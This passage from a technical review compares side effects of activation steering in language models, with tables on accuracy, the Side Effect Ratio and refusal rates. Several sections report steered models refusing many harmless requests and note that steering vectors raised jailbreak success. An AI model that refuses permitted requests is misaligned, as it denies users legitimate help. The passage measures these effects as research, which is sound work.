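ΔM(α) = M(unsteered) − M(steered at strength α)

If MMLU accuracy falls from 70% to 66%, ΔM is 4 points. Metrics for which a higher number is worse are reversed before ΔM is calculated. Otherwise, a rise in successful jailbreaks would count as an improvement.

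A retrieved passage may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues assume throughout that the model should follow it, so their success rate also measures how easily a false document can mislead the steered model.

### The Side Effect Ratio

Cho and colleagues summarise the harm done by an edit in one number, the Side Effect Ratio (SER):

SER = answers that became wrong / (answers that became wrong + answers that became right)

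The table gives their average counts for MMLU on Gemma-2-2B. The last column subtracts the answers that became wrong from those that became right.

| Method | Became wrong | Became right | SER | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrSteer, one feature | 50 | 175 | 0.25 | 125 |
| CorrSteer, one feature per layer | 182 | 697 | 0.21 | 515 |
| CorrSteer, pruned | 131 | 570 | 0.19 | 439 |
| Features chosen by mutual information | 138 | 542 | 0.20 | 404 |
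| Dense vector | 186 | 515 | 0.27 | 329 |
| Fine-tuning | 1,108 | 1,616 | 0.41 | 508 |

CorrSteer with one feature per layer spoiled 182 correct answers and fixed 697 wrong ones, so its ratio is 182/879 ≈ 0.21. Fine-tuning spoiled 1,108 and fixed 1,616, so its ratio is 1,108/2,724 ≈ 0.41. The published ratios are averages over several runs, so they can differ slightly from the ratio of the average counts, as they do in the first row. The two methods had almost the same net gain, and so almost the same final accuracy, but fine-tuning spoiled about six times as many correct answers.

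The ratio and the number of changed answers together determine the net gain:

net gain = changed answers × (1 − 2 × SER)

At an SER of 0.5, the edit breaks as many answers as it fixes, so accuracy stays the same. CorrSteer came close to this on MMLU with Llama-3.1-8B. It changed 563 answers, 264 of them from right to wrong, which gives an SER of 0.47 and a net gain of 35 correct answers.

The SER ignores how many answers changed, so a method with a low SER can still spoil many correct answers. On MMLU-Pro, a rival method that chooses features by Fisher information spoiled 6 answers and repaired 4, for an SER of 0.60. Fine-tuning spoiled 357 and repaired 418, for an SER of only 0.46. In the first two rows of the table, CorrSteer's single feature has a higher SER than its set of 25, but it spoils 50 answers compared with 182 for the set. An operator who needs to avoid spoiling correct answers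 would prefer the single feature, so a report should give both counts along with the ratio.

Cho and colleagues write that CorrSteer has a lower SER than fine-tuning on all tasks. On GSM8K, this is true of the single feature and the pruned set, but the version with one feature per layer had an SER of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for fine-tuning.

The larger limitation is that the SER covers only the benchmark where it is computed. On HarmBench, an answer becomes wrong when the model stops refusing a harmful request, so a model that refused every request, even harmless ones, would have an SER of zero there.

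### Harmless requests in CorrSteer's strength sweep

Cho and colleagues multiplied CorrSteer's coefficients by factors from 0 to 2 on Gemma-2-2B and separately measured refusals of HarmBench's 280 harmful prompts, refusals of XSTest's 169 harmless prompts, and MMLU accuracy.

| Strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
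| 1.0 (normal) | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2.0 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

At normal strength, the model refused 39 more harmful requests than before, a rise of 14 percentage points. It also refused 37 of the 169 harmless requests, up from 4, a rise of 19.5 points. Cho and colleagues' own figures therefore contradict their conclusion that the gains are a targeted safety improvement and that over-refusal remains low.

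They also call normal strength Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other setting is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Half strength and no steering are Pareto-optimal too, so the choice among the three depends on how many refusals of harmless requests an operator will accept for each harmful request refused.

Two of the paper's other measurements do not show the problem. MMLU accuracy barely changes up to normal strength, so a test of general ability would not reveal it. The overall XSTest score also hardly changes (86.4% without steering, 87.0% with it), because XSTest mixes harmless prompts with 146 harmful ones. Correctly refusing more harmful prompts can offset wrongly refusing more harmless ones.

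The paper's figures are not entirely consistent. Its SER table lists about 17 XSTest answers that became wrong, too few to include 33 new refusals of harmless prompts. The sweep may have used different features, since its refusal rate on HarmBench is also lower than in the main results.

### What KPI preserves and what SpARE loses

Zhang and colleagues checked KPI and SpARE for side effects in three ways. They steered the models on 200 questions per setting that had no knowledge conflict and that the models already answered correctly (99% to 100% without steering). They also tested the steered models on GSM8K and MMLU, which have no passages. The table gives the share of correct answers kept, the change in GSM8K accuracy in percentage points, and MMLU accuracy when the edit applies to every token.

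| Model and settings | Kept, SpARE | Kept, KPI | GSM8K, SpARE | GSM8K, KPI | MMLU, SpARE | MMLU, KPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, NQ-Swap | 88.2 | 95.0 | −6.2 | −5.2 | 24.2 | 63.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ-Swap | 84.5 | 98.0 | −4.3 | −2.1 | 26.3 | 63.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, NQ-Swap | 76.8 | 99.2 | −7.2 | −1.1 | 23.0 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, Macnoise | 82.8 | 95.2 | −5.2 | −2.5 | 24.2 | 63.3 |
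| Llama-3.1-8B, Macnoise | 82.0 | 96.7 | −3.2 | −3.1 | 30.1 | 62.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Macnoise | 95.3 | 95.5 | −9.6 | −1.6 | 23.0 | 67.1 |

The first check matters most in practice, because most passages probably agree with what the model remembers. With the NQ-Swap settings on Gemma-2-9B, SpARE corrected about 69% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 23% of the right ones. If c is the share of questions that the model would otherwise get wrong, steering at these settings corrects more answers than it spoils only when 69c > 23(1 − c). So c must exceed about 25%, which would require knowledge conflicts to be very common. For KPI, which corrected about 79% and spoiled less than 1%, c must exceed only about 1%.

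SpARE kept nearly as many answers as KPI in the last row, with Gemma-2-9B and the Macnoise settings, but that is also where it corrected far fewer answers than KPI. Its edit may have had less effect there on answers of every kind.

On GSM8K, SpARE lost 5.9 points on average and KPI lost 2.6. Most of the difference comes from Gemma-2-9B. On the two Llama models, SpARE lost 4.7 points and KPI lost 3.2. In two of the four Llama settings, the methods were within about a point of each other, which is less than the 1.3-point uncertainty Zhang and colleagues give for each score. Both methods edited only the last token of the prompt on this benchmark. The model can keep drawing on that token as it writes its whole solution, which may be why a single edit affects a long calculation.

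When the edit was limited to the last prompt token, every steered MMLU score was within 0.7 points of the unsteered one, for both methods. When Zhang and colleagues edited all tokens instead, SpARE's accuracy fell from 64–70% to 23–30%, about what random guessing among four options would give, and the model started to produce fragments of web addresses. SpARE scored 22.95% on Gemma-2-9B with both sets of features, which suggests that the model favoured the same option whatever the question.

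The test on all tokens puts SpARE at a disadvantage, because SpARE normally edits one token, with a strength tuned for that. The test still shows how much margin each edit leaves before the model breaks, and KPI's margin is clearly wider. KPI also had side effects. With the NQ-Swap settings on Gemma-2-9B, its 11 features lowered MMLU accuracy by 9.4 points.

Zhang and colleagues sometimes lowered KPI's strength to limit its side effects, but they describe no such adjustment for SpARE, so part of the gap may come from tuning.

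### Arithmetic losses in STA

The damage was also clearest on GSM8K in the experiments on STA, which keeps features that pass both an amplitude and a frequency threshold. The table gives the accuracy Wang and colleagues measured for STA and competing methods.

| Model | Unsteered | Automatically written prompt | Dense vector | SAE without STA's thresholds | STA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 67.6 | 68.6 | 68.5 | 69.1 | 65.1 |
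| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 75.7 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 72.6 | 71.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0 | 41.6 | 44.4 | 43.4 | 39.4 |

STA lost between 2.5 and 4.6 points on GSM8K, while the dense vector stayed within a point of the unsteered model. The vectors had the same length, so the size of the edit cannot explain the difference. STA's thresholds were meant to leave out features irrelevant to safety, yet the version without them did better on the benchmark in all three models. STA was safer than the dense vector in all three, by 1.5 to 3.6 points, so its selection improved safety a little but reduced arithmetic accuracy by a similar or larger amount.

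Wang and colleagues describe the side effects as minor, but their summary column obscures the largest loss. The column averages a fluency score of about 4 or 5 with the MMLU and GSM8K accuracies, which are percentages, and an average of quantities on different scales has no clear meaning. For the instruction-tuned Gemma model, the average fell by 1.9 although GSM8K accuracy fell by 4.0 percentage points.

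They recommend a steering strength between 0 and 6, where safety rises and the text stays fluent. But they also report that fluency drops sharply above 5, so 5 would be a more cautious limit. When they varied the layer, steering reduced general ability more at the layers where it improved safety most.

### Damage from a single feature

Redundant and noisy features are not the only source of side effects. An early test found that steering with one well-chosen feature also caused noticeable side effects. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) looked for a feature that would make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse unsafe requests. They listed the features that fired while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. Then they raised the activations of candidate features one at a time on 250 prompts and kept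 the feature that increased refusals most.

They steered by clamping, which sets the feature's activation to a fixed value whatever the input. They left the other features unchanged and kept the part of the model's activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so poor reconstruction cannot explain the damage. The table shows results for two clamp values and for a system prompt that asked the model to consider safety before responding.

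| Percentage | Unsteered | System prompt | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused (WildGuard) | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Safe requests refused (WildGuard) | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Safe requests refused (XSTest) | 21.6 | 55.2 | 36.4 | 45.6 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

Steering with the feature worked, but it lowered accuracy far more than the prompt did. Although the steered model refused too readily, O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in its benchmark answers. Its accuracy fell in every category of MMLU, including mathematics, and it chose option C much more often than the others.

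O'Brien and colleagues then clamped an unrelated feature that makes the model talk about Western philosophy. Accuracy often fell even further, so the damage is not specific to steering for safety. Refusal steering in Llama-3.1-8B also lowered MMLU accuracy, from 68.0% to 59.1%. O'Brien and colleagues used a small SAE on one early layer, and suggest that the finer features of a larger SAE might steer more precisely. They also used high clamp values, because the model's output rarely changed at values below 10.

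Dense steering vectors, which involve no selection of SAE features, also have side effects. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found that they made jailbreaks more successful across all the attack types and steered behaviours it tested. A learned correction called CAST removes much of this increase while keeping scores on MMLU, GSM8K and two other benchmarks within a few points of those with the original vector. The component that weakens safety therefore seems to be at least partly separate from the one that produces the wanted behaviour.

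In SteerScope, Yang and colleagues tested most of their 23 methods, which include single SAE features and many kinds of dense vector, at a range of strengths. Target success and side effects generally rose together. Methods that learn their edit by training on examples tended to have a better trade-off between the two. With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, steering often still had its intended effect, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant to the instruction.

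Redundant features therefore explain only some of the damage. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that removing them helps, but steering strength, overlap between directions and the model's reuse of those directions can cause harm even when steering uses only one feature.

### Predicting side effects before steering

Testing every feature for side effects costs many runs of the model. Duan tried to forecast them from statistics that need no steering. He defined two targets. The stability of a feature is how consistently it pushes the model's output in one direction:

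stability of f = mean over texts of cos(change in output scores on this text, average change)

A value of 1 means that the feature has the same kind of effect everywhere. The other target, collateral, counts the frequently active features in a later layer whose activation changes by more than 0.05. Duan also divides this count by the size of the change in the output scores, so that features don't look worse just for having stronger effects.

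The predictors describe the geometry of the SAE's weights (for example, how close a decoder direction lies to its neighbours), how the feature fires, which features fire with it, and how broadly its direction would directly affect the output scores. For 300 features in each of four models, Duan fitted a linear model on four fifths of the features and used it to predict the values for the rest. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and measured values when predictors based on activation size are left out.

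| Model | Stability | Number of disturbed features | Benefit of screening on new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.55 | 0.56 | More stable, less collateral |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | More stable |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | Slightly less collateral |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | Less collateral |

These correlations are moderate and clearly stronger than those from firing frequency or activation size alone. The last column reports a more practical test, in which Duan ranked features that the linear model had not seen, then steered with the 25 to 32 predicted to be cleanest and the same number predicted to be messiest. In Llama-3.1-8B, the clean group caused 0.21 units of collateral per unit of effect, a quarter less than the messy group's 0.28. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 0.433 and 0.450, a gap too small to matter much.

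The best single predictor varied from model to model. When Duan replaced Llama's 32K SAE with a 128K one, prediction still worked but the benefit of screening became less stable. An operator would therefore have to refit the predictor for each model and SAE, which requires steering with a sample of features.

Duan found that features in crowded regions of GPT-2-small's SAE tended to disturb more later features. Khan and colleagues found that such features usually need less strength to raise refusals, and they suspect that these features also carry more risk. If Duan's result holds in larger models, the features that are easiest to steer may also disturb the most, which would be a problem for anyone who selects features by how little strength they need.

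Duan's measurements also don't directly capture the damage that matters in practice. Collateral is a count of disturbed SAE features on short Wikipedia texts, and nobody has shown that it predicts lost GSM8K accuracy or refusals of harmless requests. Duan steered mainly at a strength of 1, whereas KPI pushes its main feature on Gemma-2-9B by 54. At a strength of 2 in GPT-2-small, the features predicted to be clean had already lost some of their advantage in collateral. Each test steered with only one feature, so the forecasts don't cover how side effects combine when many features are steered together.

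### Comparing methods fairly

Steering strengths can't be compared directly across methods because each method multiplies a different quantity. SpARE's strength of 3 multiplies a capped change in activation, KPI's 0.9 multiplies a feature's largest recorded activation, and STA's 1 multiplies a difference between two means. Setting all three to the same number would not make the edits the same size.

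Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, match methods by how much they change the model's predictions. They measure this output shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities without steering, p₀, and with it, p_α:

D(α) = mean over texts of Σ p₀(token) log [ p₀(token) / p_α(token) ]

Suppose only two tokens are possible and steering lowers the probability of the likelier one from 0.90 to 0.78. The shift is 0.9 × log(0.90/0.78) + 0.1 × log(0.10/0.22) ≈ 0.05, using natural logarithms. Kaneko and colleagues used 0.05 as their main budget and 0.01 and 0.10 as checks, and fixed all three before looking at any test results. For each method, they tried a range of strengths on separate development texts, interpolated to find the strength that produced the budgeted shift, and then ran the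 test. They also compared each method with its own output at strength zero, because some methods pass activations through a sparse network, which changes the output even without steering.

Two steering methods can change a model's output probabilities by the same amount without being equally precise. One may move probability towards the passage's answer and the other towards random words. Comparing the methods at equal output shifts should reveal this difference, as long as the researcher also measures success and side effects.

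For knowledge conflicts, it makes more sense to calibrate the methods to produce equal shifts on ordinary text, where the output should stay the same, and then count how many conflict answers each method corrects. On conflict questions, a successful edit has to change the prediction a lot because the answer itself changes, so matching the shift there would hold back whichever method works best.

Another approach is to plot target success against side effects as the strength of each method rises, as Yang and colleagues do, so that a method cannot look good because of a favourable choice of strength. Zhang and colleagues' side-effect checks compare KPI and SpARE at one strength each per setting. KPI did better on both success and preserved answers in all six settings. This is a strong result, but SpARE may have been steering too hard, as it may have on FaithEval. Testing both methods at a range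 of strengths and plotting corrected answers against spoiled ones would show whether this explains the difference.

Random-feature controls also need to match the size of the method's edit, since an oversized control breaks the model and makes almost any method look good by comparison. In each layer, the researcher should rescale the sum of the random features to the length of the method's combined vector, and repeat this with several random sets. If the edit depends on the input, as SpARE's does, the lengths have to match on every prompt.

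Comparing an SAE-based method with a dense vector of the same length shows whether the SAE contributes anything. In STA's case, the dense vector gave nearly the same safety with almost no loss in arithmetic. Plain prompting needs no access to the model's activations and is often the strongest baseline. In SteerScope, no activation steering method achieved higher target success than a good prompt without causing more side effects, on either Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B. On the larger model, a trained method called A-PSR raised expression of the target concept by 1.30 on a two-point scale, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the side-effect measures.

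That result covers working a given concept into an answer, which is easy to ask for in a prompt. The suite includes single SAE features but not SpARE, STA or KPI. Prompting may be a weaker alternative to steering for knowledge conflicts, where adding a few examples to the prompt corrected only 8% to 23% of answers in Zhang and colleagues' tests. They did not report how many correct answers those prompts made wrong, so the side effects of steering and prompting on this task have not been compared.
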